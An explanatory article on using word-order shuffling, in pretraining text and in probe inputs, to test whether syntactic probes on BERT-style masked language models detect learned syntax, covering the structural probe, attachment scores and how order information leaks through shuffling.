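# Word-order shuffling as a test of syntactic probes

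## Syntactic probes and the reason for shuffling words

A syntactic probe is a small classifier trained to recover a sentence's grammatical structure from a language model's internal vectors. Such probes became popular in 2019, when they recovered much of the structure that linguists had annotated in English sentences, even though the language models had learned only from plain text. Many researchers concluded that the models had picked up syntax on their own. Others suspected that probes could recover most of a sentence's structure from little more than its words, regardless of their order.

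Researchers use shuffling to decide between the two explanations. They scramble the words either in a model's training text or in the sentences they give it after training, then check whether the probe still works. Most of the central experiments date from 2019 to 2022 and used models from that period.

### Masked language models and their vectors

These models are mainly masked language models, especially BERT, which Google released in 2018, and RoBERTa, a retrained version from Facebook. Training hides some of the words in a text, and the model learns to assign a high probability to the missing words based on the words on both sides. Given *The old ___ chased a small cat*, it should rate *dog* as much more likely than *quickly*. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) have the model make predictions for 15% of the tokens in each batch. A token is a word or, for rarer words, a piece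 of one, called a subword. The training uses no labels such as "noun" or "subject".

The model represents each token as a vector, which in the smaller version of BERT is a list of 768 numbers. The vectors pass through 12 layers, and in each layer every token's vector takes in information from the others. The vector for *dog* in *The old dog chased a small cat* therefore differs from the vector for *dog* in a sentence about hot dogs. A probe works on these context-dependent vectors. When the model has split a word into subwords, researchers commonly average the subword vectors to get one vector per word, as in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025).

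BERT's layers compare the contents of vectors and have no built-in representation of token order, so BERT adds the order at the input. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes each input vector as the sum of a token embedding (which word it is), a position embedding (where it stands in the sequence) and a segment embedding (which of two texts it belongs to). Without position embeddings, BERT would produce the same vector for *dog* in *The old dog chased a small cat* and *A small cat chased the old dog*, because the two sentences contain the same seven words.

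### Dependency trees and attachment scores

Most of these probes try to recover a dependency tree. Dependency grammar describes a sentence "solely in terms of directed binary grammatical relations between the words" (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2021). Every word is attached to exactly one other word, its head, except the root, which is usually the main verb.

In *The old dog chased a small cat*, the root is *chased*. *Dog* depends on it as the subject and *cat* as the object. *The* and *old* depend on *dog*, and *a* and *small* depend on *cat*. Every word except the root depends on one other word, so the seven words have six links.

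Suppose that a program gets the tree slightly wrong by making *chased* the head of *small*, and *small* the head of *cat*. The unlabeled attachment score (UAS) is the percentage of words with the correct head, where the root counts as correct if the program also made it the root. Only *small* and *cat* have the wrong heads, so the UAS is 5 out of 7, or 71%. The undirected version (UUAS) ignores which end of a link is the head and leaves out the root. The link between *small* and *cat* now counts as correct, so the program has found 5 of the 6 links and its UUAS is 83%. Over a whole corpus, evaluators usually divide the total number of correct links by the total number of links, so that each link counts equally.

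Neither number means much without a comparison. A program that uses no grammar and links each word to the next one would find *old–dog*, *dog–chased* and *small–cat*, and reach a UUAS of 50% on this sentence.

### The structural probe

The best-known syntactic probe comes from Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*. Earlier probes had tested for single pieces of grammatical information, but Hewitt and Manning tested whether a model's vectors contain the entire syntax tree.

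Their starting point is that a tree defines a distance between any two words, which is the number of links on the path between them. *Dog* and *chased* are 1 apart, *dog* and *cat* are 2 apart, and *The* and *small* are 4 apart. This has little to do with distance in the sentence, where *The* and *old* are neighbours even though they are 2 apart in the tree. The full set of distances fixes the tree, since words at distance 1 are exactly the linked ones. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) states formally that undirected trees and sets of tree distances correspond one to one. If the distances between word vectors matched the distances in the tree, the geometry of the vectors would encode the tree.

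Raw vectors will not match, because they also carry meaning, topic and much else. The probe therefore looks for a linear map, a matrix B, that keeps the relevant directions and discards the rest. In the usual setting B takes the 768 numbers of each vector down to 64. For two words with vectors hᵢ and hⱼ, the probe's predicted distance is

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ(B(hᵢ − hⱼ)).

In words: subtract one vector from the other, apply B, and add up the squares of the resulting numbers. Training adjusts B, and only B, to make these predictions agree with the tree distances d(wᵢ, wⱼ) in sentences that linguists have annotated. The quantity to minimise is

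Σₛ (1/|s|²) Σᵢ,ⱼ | d(wᵢ, wⱼ) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |,

where s runs over the sentences and |s| is the number of words in each. Dividing by |s|² stops long sentences, which have many more pairs of words, from dominating. The language model itself stays frozen throughout.

Without the square, distances between words could not match those in the tree, even for the example sentence. *The*, *old* and *chased* are each one step from *dog* and two steps from one another. In ordinary space, *dog* would have to lie at the midpoint of every pair of them, which would force two different words onto the same point. Squared distances can match the tree exactly if *chased* is at the origin, each of the six links has its own axis, and every word is placed one unit along the axis of each link that separates it from *chased*. *Dog* and *cat* then differ by one unit on two axes, so their squared distance is 2, as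 in the tree. Hewitt's blog post about the method, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, adds that training on squared distances also worked considerably better in practice.

To get a tree from the predicted distances, one computes the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. Prim's algorithm, a standard way to do this, starts from any word and repeatedly adds the shortest link between a connected word and an unconnected one. Suppose the probe predicts a distance of 1.4 between *small* and *chased*, 1.7 between *cat* and *chased*, and 0.9 between *small* and *cat*. The algorithm then links *chased* to *small* and *small* to *cat*, which produces the faulty tree scored above.

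Distances do not show which word in a link is the head, so the structural probe is normally scored by UUAS rather than UAS. To find the direction, Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe to make the squared length of a word's transformed vector equal the word's depth in the tree. The depth is 0 for *chased*, 1 for *dog* and *cat*, and 2 for the rest. Kulmizev and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, combined the two probes to obtain full directed trees.

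Syntactic probes score highly. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) reports a replication on the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated newspaper text. The peak UUAS was 81.5% for BERT-base, or roughly four links in five, and 78.3% for GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model that predicts the next word.

### What a successful probe might mean

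Hewitt and Manning read their results as evidence that whole syntax trees are implicit in the geometry of these models. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, summarise the general form of this argument: when a probe performs well on a model's vectors, "it is argued that that model implicitly encodes syntax".

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, reached a similar conclusion with a different probe. They trained classifiers on BERT's layers for eight tasks, including parts of speech, dependency relations and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The layers responsible for each task came in the order of a traditional language-processing system, with parts of speech first and coreference last. In their introduction, they leave open whether such models learn linguistic abstractions "or are simply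 modeling complex co-occurrence statistics". They conclude that their results add to the evidence that such networks can represent "the types of syntactic and semantic abstractions traditionally believed necessary" to process language.

Co-occurrence statistics record which words tend to appear in the same sentence, whatever their order. According to the rival explanation, these statistics and the identity of the words are enough to guess most of a tree. Suppose a guesser sees the seven words of the example sentence in no particular order: *a, cat, chased, dog, old, small, the*. There is one verb and there are two nouns, so both nouns almost certainly attach to the verb. The articles and adjectives must attach to the nouns, and the only doubt is which goes with which. Choosing a noun at random for each of those four words would on average get four of the six links right, a UUAS of 67%, which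 is better than linking neighbouring words. The guesser would do better still if *old* appears with *dog* more often than with *cat*. An unlabeled score doesn't depend on who chased whom, because *A small cat chased the old dog* has the same six links.

The guesser relies on the fact that articles depend on nouns, but the probe can learn this from its own training data. Vigneaux and colleagues trained their probes on about 800,000 annotated links. Researchers often have this worry about supervised probes. In another check, the control task, they train the same kind of probe on random labels to measure how much it can memorise without help from the model.

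Tenney and colleagues found signs of the problem in their own data. In one set of examples, 89% of part-of-speech tags were correct at the bottom of the network, where a vector reflects only the token and not its context. They attributed the large share of examples that were correct in the early layers to shortcuts, since "many cases can be guessed from shallow statistics".

Hewitt and Manning had guarded against the simplest version of the rival explanation. They ran their probe on several baselines, including vectors without any context and vectors combined with those of other words by simple methods that use no learned grammar, and found no comparable trees. Pretraining a model on shuffled text adds a baseline they lacked, one that has had as much pretraining as BERT and has learned which words occur together, but has never seen English word order.

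Shuffling does not address a separate objection, which is that a model may make its predictions without using the information a probe can extract. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) point this out in *The Grammar of Transformers*, a review of 337 articles on syntax in language models. They suspect that growing awareness of such limits explains why probing has become less common. Among the articles they collected, probing studies of models that read in both directions, such as BERT, fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023.

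### Two ways to take word order away

The test suits English because English marks grammatical relations largely by word order. Nothing in the form of *dog* or *cat* marks it as subject or object, and *small* modifies *cat* because it stands in front of it. In a language with rich case endings, the words themselves would still mark many grammatical relations after shuffling. The best-known shuffling experiment, in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (Sinha, Jia and colleagues, 2021), relies on this property of English. Shuffling words within a sentence destroys order but leaves co-occurrence intact, so the two explanations predict different results.

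Sinha and colleagues pretrained copies of RoBERTa on text altered in several ways. For the word-shuffled model, they put the words of each sentence in random order. For the n-gram-shuffled models, they kept some runs of two, three or four words together and shuffled the pieces. The unigram-resampled model learned from words drawn at random according to their frequency in the corpus, which removed even the information about which words tend to occur together. The table shows a possible result of applying each treatment to the example and what remains for a model to learn from.

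| | Word shuffling | 2-gram shuffling | Unigram resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible result | *dog a cat The small chased old* | *dog chased small cat The old a* | *of river the and seven was it* |
| Word identity | All seven words remain | All seven words remain | Only each word's frequency in the corpus |
| Co-occurrence | Intact | Intact | None |
| Neighbours | Only by chance | Some pairs, here *dog chased*, *small cat* and *The old* | Only by chance, except inside names |
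| Sentence length | Intact, along with its link to the words | Intact, along with its link to the words | Unrelated to the words |

The comparison model, called the natural-order model, has the same architecture but is pretrained on the unaltered text. A probe that detects grammar learned from word order should do well on the natural-order model and badly on the word-shuffled one. If it does almost equally well on both, its score on the natural-order model is poor evidence of syntax, though that model may still have learned syntax that the probe can't reliably detect. The unigram-resampled model sets a lower bound, because a probe's score on it can't depend on anything the model learned from sentences.

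Shuffled pretraining thus tests whether the probe's success requires anything that a model can learn only from ordered text. Researchers normally train and score the probe on sentences in their natural order.

Shuffled input reverses this arrangement. The model has learned from ordinary text, and researchers scramble the sentences they give it when they probe. This tests whether the vectors reflect the word order of the particular sentence, or whether the same words in any order would yield much the same tree. If a probe on normal BERT still links *old* to *dog* and *small* to *cat* when the model is given *dog a cat The small chased old*, those links cannot come from the order of the words in the input. BERT may have filled them in from what it learned about the words in pretraining, when order was available.

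A drop in the score is harder to interpret with shuffled input than with shuffled pretraining. Normal training data contains little that resembles a scrambled sentence, so a normally trained model's vectors may change simply because the input is unfamiliar. Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned their models on shuffled examples of language tasks and tested them on ordered ones. On three of the tasks, the model pretrained on shuffled words did better than the natural-order model. They suspected this was because the natural-order model represents scrambled and ordinary sentences very differently.

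## How training text is shuffled and what order information survives

A model pretrained on scrambled sentences still has some chance to learn English word order, although the shuffling test assumes it has none. In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues (2022) found that shuffling leaves traces of the original order, and how much remains depends on how the shuffling is done.

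### The models and their training text

Sinha and colleagues trained all their models with the RoBERTa-base architecture, which has 12 layers, 12 attention heads and 125 million parameters. The unaltered text was 16 gigabytes from the Toronto Books Corpus and English Wikipedia. Each model received 100,000 parameter updates, which took up to 72 hours on 64 graphics processors. For each main version of the text, they trained three models from different random seeds to separate the effect of the text from chance variation in training.

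Facebook's public RoBERTa-base had much more training, with 160 gigabytes of text and 500,000 updates. The shuffled models should therefore be compared with the natural-order model, which had the same amount of text and number of updates as they did. Sinha and colleagues released their models, so others could test them without retraining them. Abdou and colleagues ran many of their experiments on these models, and Vigneaux and colleagues still used the word-shuffled one as a control in 2026.

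### The shuffling algorithm

The shuffling function comes from Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, who wrote it to scramble the test sentences of a language task. For single words it works like this:

1. Split the sentence into words.
2. Set the random number generator to a given seed.
3. Put the words in random order.
4. Count the words that stand in their original position. If there are any, go back to step 3.
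5. Join the words into a new sentence.

If step 3 turns *The old dog chased a small cat* into *cat old The dog small a chased*, the function discards the result because *old* is still the second word. It would accept *dog a cat The small chased old*, in which all seven words have moved.

Sinha and colleagues give the number of possible shuffles of an N-word sentence as (N − 1)!, which is too low for sentences of more than three words. For seven words, 6! is 720, but 1,854 of the 5,040 possible orders leave no word in place. In all but the shortest sentences, about 37% of random orders meet this condition, so the function needs two or three attempts on average. It produces one shuffled version of each sentence, which keeps the corpus the same size.

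The n-gram version picks a random starting point and joins the n words that begin there into one unit. It repeats this with the remaining words until no run of n unjoined words is left. It then shuffles the units by the same rule, so that no unit keeps its place.

In the six-word sentence *The dog chased a small cat*, with n = 4, the function might join *dog chased a small*. That leaves three units: *The*, *dog chased a small* and *cat*. (The paper gives the new length as N − (n + 1), which would be one unit. The correct formula is N − n + 1.) Only two orders move all three units:

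- *dog chased a small cat The*
- *cat The dog chased a small*

Both orders rotate the sentence and keep four of its five original pairs of neighbours, whichever four words the function joins. So 4-gram shuffling changes short sentences very little.

The single-word version of the function also allows two neighbouring words to end up next to each other again, as long as both have moved. In the original language task, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues dropped examples with very short sentences, typically those under six tokens, because these have too few possible orders. The description of the pretraining corpus includes no such cut-off.

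The scrambled examples in *UnNatural Language Inference* keep their capital letters and final full stop. A capital shows which word came first in the original sentence, unless it belongs to a name. If the pretraining text also keeps its capitals, a model could learn from them which words tend to begin English sentences.

### The full set of models

Besides the word-shuffled and n-gram-shuffled models, Sinha and colleagues built several baselines and variants. The table lists them all, with the labels used in their paper and in Abdou and colleagues' paper.

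| Model | Training text | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Natural-order | Unaltered | M_N, Orig |
| Word-shuffled | Words of each sentence in random order | M1, Shuf.n1 |
| n-gram-shuffled | Runs of 2, 3 or 4 words glued together, then shuffled within the sentence | M2 to M4, Shuf.n2 to Shuf.n4 |
| Varied-seed | As for the word-shuffled model, but with more than one shuffling seed | M1* |
| 512-token-shuffled | Several sentences joined into a block of up to 512 tokens, words shuffled across the block | M512 |
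| Unigram-resampled | Words drawn at random according to their frequency in the corpus | M_UG, Shuf.Corpus |
| Uniformly resampled | Words drawn at random, ignoring how frequent they are | M_UF |
| No-position | Unaltered, but the model has no position embeddings | M_NP, Nopos |
| Untrained | None: the parameters keep their random starting values | M_RI |

For the unigram-resampled text, Sinha and colleagues used a program that recognises names and treated each name, such as *New York*, as a single word. The model can therefore learn a little about which words go together inside names. The uniformly resampled model did about as well as the unigram-resampled one on the language tasks, or slightly better. Realistic word frequencies apparently help a model little when the words have no context.

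They also measured each model's perplexity (how badly it predicts words) on ordinary Wikipedia text. Perplexity was lowest for the natural-order model and rose step by step through the 4-gram, 3-gram, 2-gram and word-shuffled models. It was higher still for the unigram-resampled model and highest for the no-position model.

The 512-token-shuffled model shows that position embeddings can be useful for more than word order. RoBERTa typically trains on blocks of up to 512 tokens, which usually contain many sentences. When each sentence is shuffled separately, its words stay close together, so a model with position embeddings can work out roughly which words shared a sentence. Shuffling the whole block removes this information.

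The model trained on such blocks did worse than the word-shuffled model on language tasks. On PAWS, where a model must decide whether two sentences with nearly the same words mean the same thing, it scored 77.3%, although its score varied by more than 12 points between runs. The word-shuffled model scored 89.7% and the no-position model 57.2%. Sinha and colleagues take the block-trained model's lead over the no-position model as evidence that position embeddings matter during training even when the order is artificial. Part of that lead may come from the final training on the task itself, which used ordered sentences, because a model without position embeddings could not learn from their order.

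### One seed for every sentence

A random number generator that starts from the same seed always produces the same numbers. To make their corpus reproducible, Sinha and colleagues used one seed for every sentence, so sentences of the same length could all get the same permutation. If *The old dog chased a small cat* became *dog a cat The small chased old*, the fourth word of every other seven-word sentence might also move to sixth place.

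Deterministic shuffling applies the same permutation to every sentence of a given length, so anyone who knew the permutations could restore the original text exactly. *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026) uses it for this reason. The shuffling makes the shortest possible description of a text only marginally longer, since only the list of permutations has to be added. The worry is that a large model could learn the permutations and, with them, English syntax.

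Sinha and colleagues saw this problem and trained the varied-seed model to check for it. If the original word-shuffled model had been exploiting repeated permutations, a model trained with varied seeds should do worse. But after fine-tuning, the varied-seed model scored 91.99% on PAWS, compared with 89.69% for the original. On CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, it scored 50.14 compared with 31.07, where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect. On the other six tasks, the two models were within half a point of each other.

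The rise on CoLA is probably noise. Sinha and colleagues suggest it comes from different starting values, and CoLA scores were unstable for all their models. The natural-order model, for example, averaged 52.45 with a standard deviation of 21 points.

They conclude that the model can hardly have reconstructed the original sentences, but their check does not fully support this. According to the text of their appendix, every sentence in a shard (a fifth of the corpus) had a different seed. According to the caption of the results table, the seeds differed between shards. If the caption is right, each sentence length had five permutations instead of one, and a model that could learn one could probably learn five.

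The comparison also covers only language tasks that involve fine-tuning on ordinary sentences, and both models could have learned the missing word order during that fine-tuning. Sinha and colleagues report no syntactic probes on the varied-seed model, so it is unclear whether the shared seed affected the probe scores.

### How many neighbours survive by chance

Even a perfectly random shuffle leaves some neighbours together. Take two neighbouring words in a sentence of N words and ask how often the second still comes directly after the first. Treat the pair as one unit. There are then N − 1 units, which can stand in (N − 1)! orders, out of N! orders for the whole sentence. The probability is

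(N − 1)! / N! = 1/N.

A sentence of N words has N − 1 pairs of adjacent words. On average, (N − 1)/N of these pairs stay adjacent and in order after shuffling, which is just under one per sentence regardless of length. For seven words the average is 0.86. Requiring every word to change position raises it slightly, to 0.98, because this excludes orders in which part of the sentence stays where it was.

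A pair of adjacent words makes up a larger share of a shorter sentence. It is one of four pairs in a five-word sentence but one of 19 in a 20-word sentence.

Sinha and colleagues measured the overlap on a million sentences with BLEU, a score that researchers developed for machine translation. BLEU compares a text with a reference and computes the share of its words, pairs of words, and so on, that also occur in the reference. For the word-shuffled corpus, BLEU-2 was 0.493. It is easy to read this as half of all pairs surviving, but BLEU-2 averages two numbers:

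BLEU-2 = √(p₁ × p₂),

where p₁ is the share of single words that match and p₂ the share of pairs. Shuffling neither adds nor removes words, so p₁ is 1 and p₂ is 0.493², or about 24%. The table gives the same conversion for the other models. It is approximate, because the reported scores are averages over many sentences. BLEU-4, in the last column, also takes runs of three and four words into account.

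| Model | BLEU-2 | Implied share of pairs intact | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-shuffled | 0.493 | 24% | 0.040 |
| 2-gram-shuffled | 0.754 | 57% | 0.226 |
| 3-gram-shuffled | 0.824 | 68% | 0.405 |
| 4-gram-shuffled | 0.811 | 66% | 0.553 |

Even 24% is more than chance should produce. It is about what one would expect from five-word sentences, and sentences in books and on Wikipedia are usually longer. A 20-word sentence with one surviving pair would have a BLEU-2 of only 0.23. Repeated words add some accidental matches. The result also depends on how one handles sentences in which no pair survives and on whether one counts words or subwords, and Sinha and colleagues specify neither. Their scores are therefore more useful for comparing the models with one another than for estimating how much order the word-shuffled text contains.

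The 4-gram-shuffled text has a higher BLEU-4 than the 3-gram-shuffled text but a slightly lower BLEU-2. BLEU-2 is probably lower because longer runs are harder to fit into a sentence, so the function leaves more words outside any run.

### Three ways in which order information leaks

RoBERTa learns its position embeddings during training, and one can calculate how strongly the embeddings for any two positions correlate. In models trained on shuffled text, nearby positions had similar embeddings, and the similarity fell with distance. It depended on how far apart two positions were rather than on where they were in the sequence. Models trained on normal text develop the same kind of pattern, which amounts to a learned notion of distance between tokens. Abdou and colleagues started by asking why a model would learn distances from text in which the word order is random.

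Abdou and colleagues looked for the cause with much smaller models, because training more full-size models would have been expensive. Each was a RoBERTa with a single attention head and vectors a twelfth of the usual size, trained for 24 hours on one graphics processor. The training text was 100,000 sentences from the Toronto Books Corpus, with a vocabulary of 5,000 subwords. These models are too small to be useful for language tasks, but the researchers could use them to test one change to the training text at a time. They identified three leaks of word-order information.

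The first comes from the moment at which the shuffling happens. Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words and only afterwards split them into subwords, so the pieces of a word always stayed together and in the right order. Suppose a model splits *dalmatian* into *dal*, *mat* and *ian*. Here is how the two possible procedures might treat *The dalmatian chased a small cat*:

- Shuffling before splitting: *cat small dal mat ian The a chased*
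- Shuffling after splitting: *mat a cat dal The small chased ian*

With the first procedure, a model can better guess the hidden piece between *dal* and *ian* by using the tokens directly before and after it, which requires position embeddings that identify neighbours. It can learn these from thousands of longer words, even if training never rewards it for connecting one whole word to the next. When it later processes an ordinary sentence, the same mechanism links neighbouring words.

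Abdou and colleagues compared two small models, one trained on text shuffled before it was split into subwords and the other on text shuffled afterward. In both, the correlations between position embeddings changed from positive to negative as the distance between positions grew. Only the model trained on text shuffled before splitting also showed bands of stronger and weaker correlation, like those in the full-size models.

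They then examined attention, the mechanism by which each token takes in information from others. For every token in 100 sentences, they recorded the distance to the token it attended to most. Even in its first layers, the full-size word-shuffled model tended to favour adjacent tokens, while the no-position model spread its attention more evenly. The small models showed a similar difference depending on when the text was shuffled.

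This leak may be larger in the small models than in full-size ones. The small models' vocabulary of 5,000 subwords is about a tenth the size of RoBERTa's, so it splits many more words into pieces. Abdou and colleagues did not train a full-size model on text shuffled after splitting, so their experiments show that the leak exists and how it works, but not how many points it adds to any score.

The second leak is the chance overlap calculated above. Abdou and colleagues measured it by counting how many pairs of neighbouring subwords survived shuffling in 50,000 sentences, without training a separate model. They found a significant overlap, especially when they shuffled before splitting words into subwords. They argue that short sentences often keep some original pairs, which strengthens the association between words that were neighbours.

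This leak is probably smaller than it sounds. When an N-word sentence is shuffled uniformly, each word has the same 1/N chance of landing directly before any other word. *Old* is no more likely to land directly before *dog* than directly after it, or than directly before *cat*. The model therefore cannot distinguish neighbours that survived the shuffle from accidental ones. It can still learn that two words often share a short sentence, which is a form of co-occurrence.

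Two features of the shuffling procedure preserve some information about the original order. First, every word must move, which makes neighbouring words slightly more likely to stay together. In a seven-word sentence, an original pair stays together 16% of the time, compared with an average of 14% for all ordered pairs. Second, all sentences of the same length share a seed and therefore a permutation. If the permutation for seven-word sentences happens to keep the second and third words together, it does so in every seven-word sentence in the corpus, and a model can learn this pattern.

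The third leak remains even when shuffling comes after splitting. Sentence length is related to word choice, partly because genres differ in sentence length and partly because of set phrases such as *thank you*. If each training input holds one sentence, a token in position 30 must come from a sentence of at least 30 tokens, so words typical of long sentences will be more common there than in position 3. Positions 30 and 31 will have nearly the same mix of words, so it helps the model to give these positions similar embeddings.

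Abdou and colleagues tested this with two more small models. For one, they shuffled the tokens across the whole corpus but kept the original sentence lengths, which broke any link between a sentence's length and its words. This model's position embeddings showed no correlations. For the other, they split the vocabulary into two halves with about the same total frequency, then took 80% of the tokens in short sentences from one half and 80% of those in long sentences from the other. The correlations reappeared, although this text has no word order or grammar.

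The 80% figure is artificial, and the link between length and vocabulary is surely looser in real text. The experiment shows that such a link is enough to create a pattern in the position embeddings. A model can use this pattern to estimate roughly where a token is in the sequence, but that is different from learning that English subjects come before verbs.

### Reading word order from frozen vectors

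Abdou and colleagues also tested whether the full-size models' vectors contain information about word order. They gave the models ordinary English sentences of at most 30 tokens and trained linear classifiers on the final-layer vectors, without changing the models.

In the first test, a classifier received the vectors of two words from a sentence and had to decide which of them came first, so guessing would be right half the time. It was trained on 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples and tested on 2,000 others. In the second test, a linear regression predicted a word's position in its sentence. No word in the test data occurred in the training data, so the regression could not rely on having memorised, for example, that *however* often comes first. Its score, R², is the share of the variation in position that it explains, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average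 position.

| Model | Pair order, 2,000 examples | Pair order, 5,000 | Pair order, 10,000 | Position, R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural-order | 81.5% | 81.7% | 80.4% | 0.68 |
| Word-shuffled | 66.0% | 65.0% | 71.8% | 0.60 |
| No-position | 50.4% | 53.4% | 50.2% | 0.03 |

Abdou and colleagues conclude that shuffled models "do indeed contain substantial information about the original word order". This is true in a limited sense, because the probed sentences were given to the models in their natural order, and both the natural-order and the word-shuffled model add a position embedding to every token. The vector for *dog* in *The old dog chased a small cat* therefore starts with a component that encodes third position. If some of that component remains after 12 layers, a linear classifier can find it, whether or not the model has learned anything about English.

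The model without position embeddings fits this explanation, since its results are close to chance. The obvious missing comparison is an untrained model with position embeddings. If that model also did well, the test would mostly measure whether a network passes its input through to the end.

The tests show that the word-shuffled model does not discard position. A model could have learned to ignore the position embeddings if they had been useless for predicting words, but the leaks made them somewhat useful. The tests also show that order is easier to read from the natural-order model. On pairs, accuracy for the word-shuffled model is much nearer to 50% than to 100%, which does not support the claim by Abdou and colleagues that the classifiers extrapolate almost perfectly to positions absent from their training data.

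Researchers normally probe the word-shuffled model with ordered sentences, so its vectors encode each word's position. From its own training data, the probe could learn that an article usually belongs to a noun shortly after it, and apply this rule using those positions. A high score would then come from the probe's use of word order rather than from syntax the model acquired in pretraining. A similar score from the natural-order model would still be poor evidence that it had learned syntax, but the shuffled model's score would not prove that co-occurrence alone is enough to recover a syntax tree.

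The ability to use positions seems to come from pretraining. Abdou and colleagues added new, random position embeddings to the no-position model just before fine-tuning it on five language tasks. Results improved on only one task, where adding random noise also produced a slight gain, so they attribute the improvement to the stabilising effect of noise. Replacing the natural-order model's position embeddings with a fixed mathematical pattern made its results significantly worse. A model learns to work with particular position embeddings, and fine-tuning on a small task provides too little data to change that. The word-shuffled model therefore has an advantage over the no-position model that has little to do with what either has learned about English.

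### When a masked language model needs word order

The leaks show that a masked language model can learn to use position from scrambled text. Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022), in *Word Order Matters When You Increase Masking*, found that a model's need for position in ordered text depends on how many words are hidden during training.

When one word of the example sentence is hidden, as in *The old dog ___ a small cat*, a reader who receives the remaining words in random order can still see that a verb is missing, and *chased* is a reasonable guess. When two are hidden, as in *The ___ dog ___ a small cat*, the reader might guess that an adjective and a verb are missing, but cannot know which belongs in which gap.

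When two words in a sentence are masked, a masked language model without position embeddings receives the same marker for both gaps and cannot tell them apart, so it must make the same prediction for both.

To measure the effect, Lasri and colleagues used an artificial language. Its grammar assigns a fixed probability to every rule, so one can calculate the true probability of each way to fill a gap. They did this twice. The first calculation, pₒ, used the surrounding words in their proper order. The second, pᵤ, treated all contexts with the same words as identical, whatever their order. They then computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much is lost by using the second set of probabilities in place of the first:

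D(pₒ, pᵤ) = Σ pₒ(y|x) log [pₒ(y|x) / pᵤ(y|x)],

where x is a context with gaps and y is a way to fill them. The divergence is zero if order makes no difference. It was low with one hidden token and grew as they hid more.

They then trained two versions of BERT on this language, one with position embeddings and one without. With one hidden token, the two versions predicted about equally well. When more tokens were hidden, the version with position embeddings still matched the probabilities for ordered contexts. The other version matched those for unordered contexts, so it had not reconstructed the order from co-occurrence.

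This helps to explain why the no-position model of Sinha and colleagues had the highest perplexity. Hiding 15% of a 512-token passage leaves about 77 gaps, most of them filled with the same marker. Without positions, the model can't tell these gaps apart and has to make the same prediction for each, so it can learn little more than which words suit the passage as a whole. Although it was trained on ordinary text, it is a poor stand-in for a model that learns only which words share a sentence. The word-shuffled model comes closer to that, despite the leaks.

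Lasri and colleagues also suggest that hiding more tokens may push models to learn more about structure. They cite separate research in which hiding 40% of tokens instead of 15% gave better results on language tasks. Their own evidence comes only from an artificial language with a fixed word order. They make no claim about natural languages, where order is more flexible and nobody knows the true probabilities to compare a model against.

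## Supervised probes on models pretrained on shuffled text

Two years before Sinha and colleagues, Gauthier and Levy (2019) probed a model that had learned from scrambled text in *Linking artificial and human neural representations of language*, a study of brain activity. Eight adults had read 384 sentences in a brain scanner, and Gauthier and Levy trained linear regressions to predict BERT's vector for a sentence from a reader's scan. They then trained copies of BERT further on different tasks to see which tasks brought its vectors closer to the scans.

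### BERT fine-tuned on scrambled text

In two of these tasks, BERT continued training to fill in hidden words, but on scrambled text from the Toronto Books Corpus. One task scrambled the words within each sentence and the other within each paragraph. A control copy continued training on ordinary text. Each copy trained for 250 steps, and Gauthier and Levy repeated every run four times.

Training on scrambled paragraphs brought BERT closer to the brain scans. They suspected that it had made BERT's representation of syntax coarser, and checked this with Hewitt and Manning's structural probe. They trained the probe on sentences from the English Web Treebank, a collection of web text with annotated dependency trees. (They call their score UAS, but it is really a UUAS.)

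The score fell steadily as BERT trained on scrambled text, but it stayed well above the score for GloVe, an older set of word vectors in which each word has the same vector in every sentence. Gauthier and Levy conclude that BERT lost much but not all of its syntactic information.

The surviving score is weak evidence that co-occurrence is enough for the probe, because BERT had already learned from a great deal of ordered text. The training on scrambled text may have been too short to erase what it had learned. The model was unable to use the relative positions of words only during the last 250 steps, though Gauthier and Levy write that it could never use them during its training.

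GloVe is also an easy baseline to beat. The structural probe computes the distance between two words from the difference between their vectors. GloVe gives every *the* in a sentence the same vector, so the distance between two of them is zero whatever the probe has learned. The minimum spanning tree then links the two articles, which is almost always wrong. In Gauthier and Levy's example, the GloVe tree seems to link identical and thematically related words. BERT avoids this problem because it adds a different position embedding to each *the*.

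They also knew that scrambled text still contains clues to structure. If *ranch* and *rancher* both appear in a sentence with *dressing*, one can guess that *ranch* is the word that modifies *dressing*.

### Probe accuracy and probe complexity

Testing what a model can learn without ordered text requires pretraining it on shuffled text from the start, as Sinha and colleagues did. They took their main probe from *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020).

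A high score may partly reflect what the probe itself has learned, so researchers often keep the probe simple. Pimentel and colleagues argue that neither accuracy nor simplicity is a sound basis for choosing a probe. A complex enough probe could learn to parse from any vectors that identify the words and their order, so its score would reflect the information in the sentence rather than what the model had learned. A very simple probe can use little more than the identity of each word. In English part-of-speech tagging, the simplest probes did better with one-hot vectors, which encode only which word is present, than with BERT.

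They therefore train many probes of different sizes and plot accuracy against complexity. One of their measures of complexity is how well a probe can memorise wrong answers. For parsing, they permute the heads within each training sentence, train the probe on the result, and record how many of the permuted heads it reproduces. A probe is Pareto-optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The Pareto hypervolume is the area under the curve that these optimal probes form.

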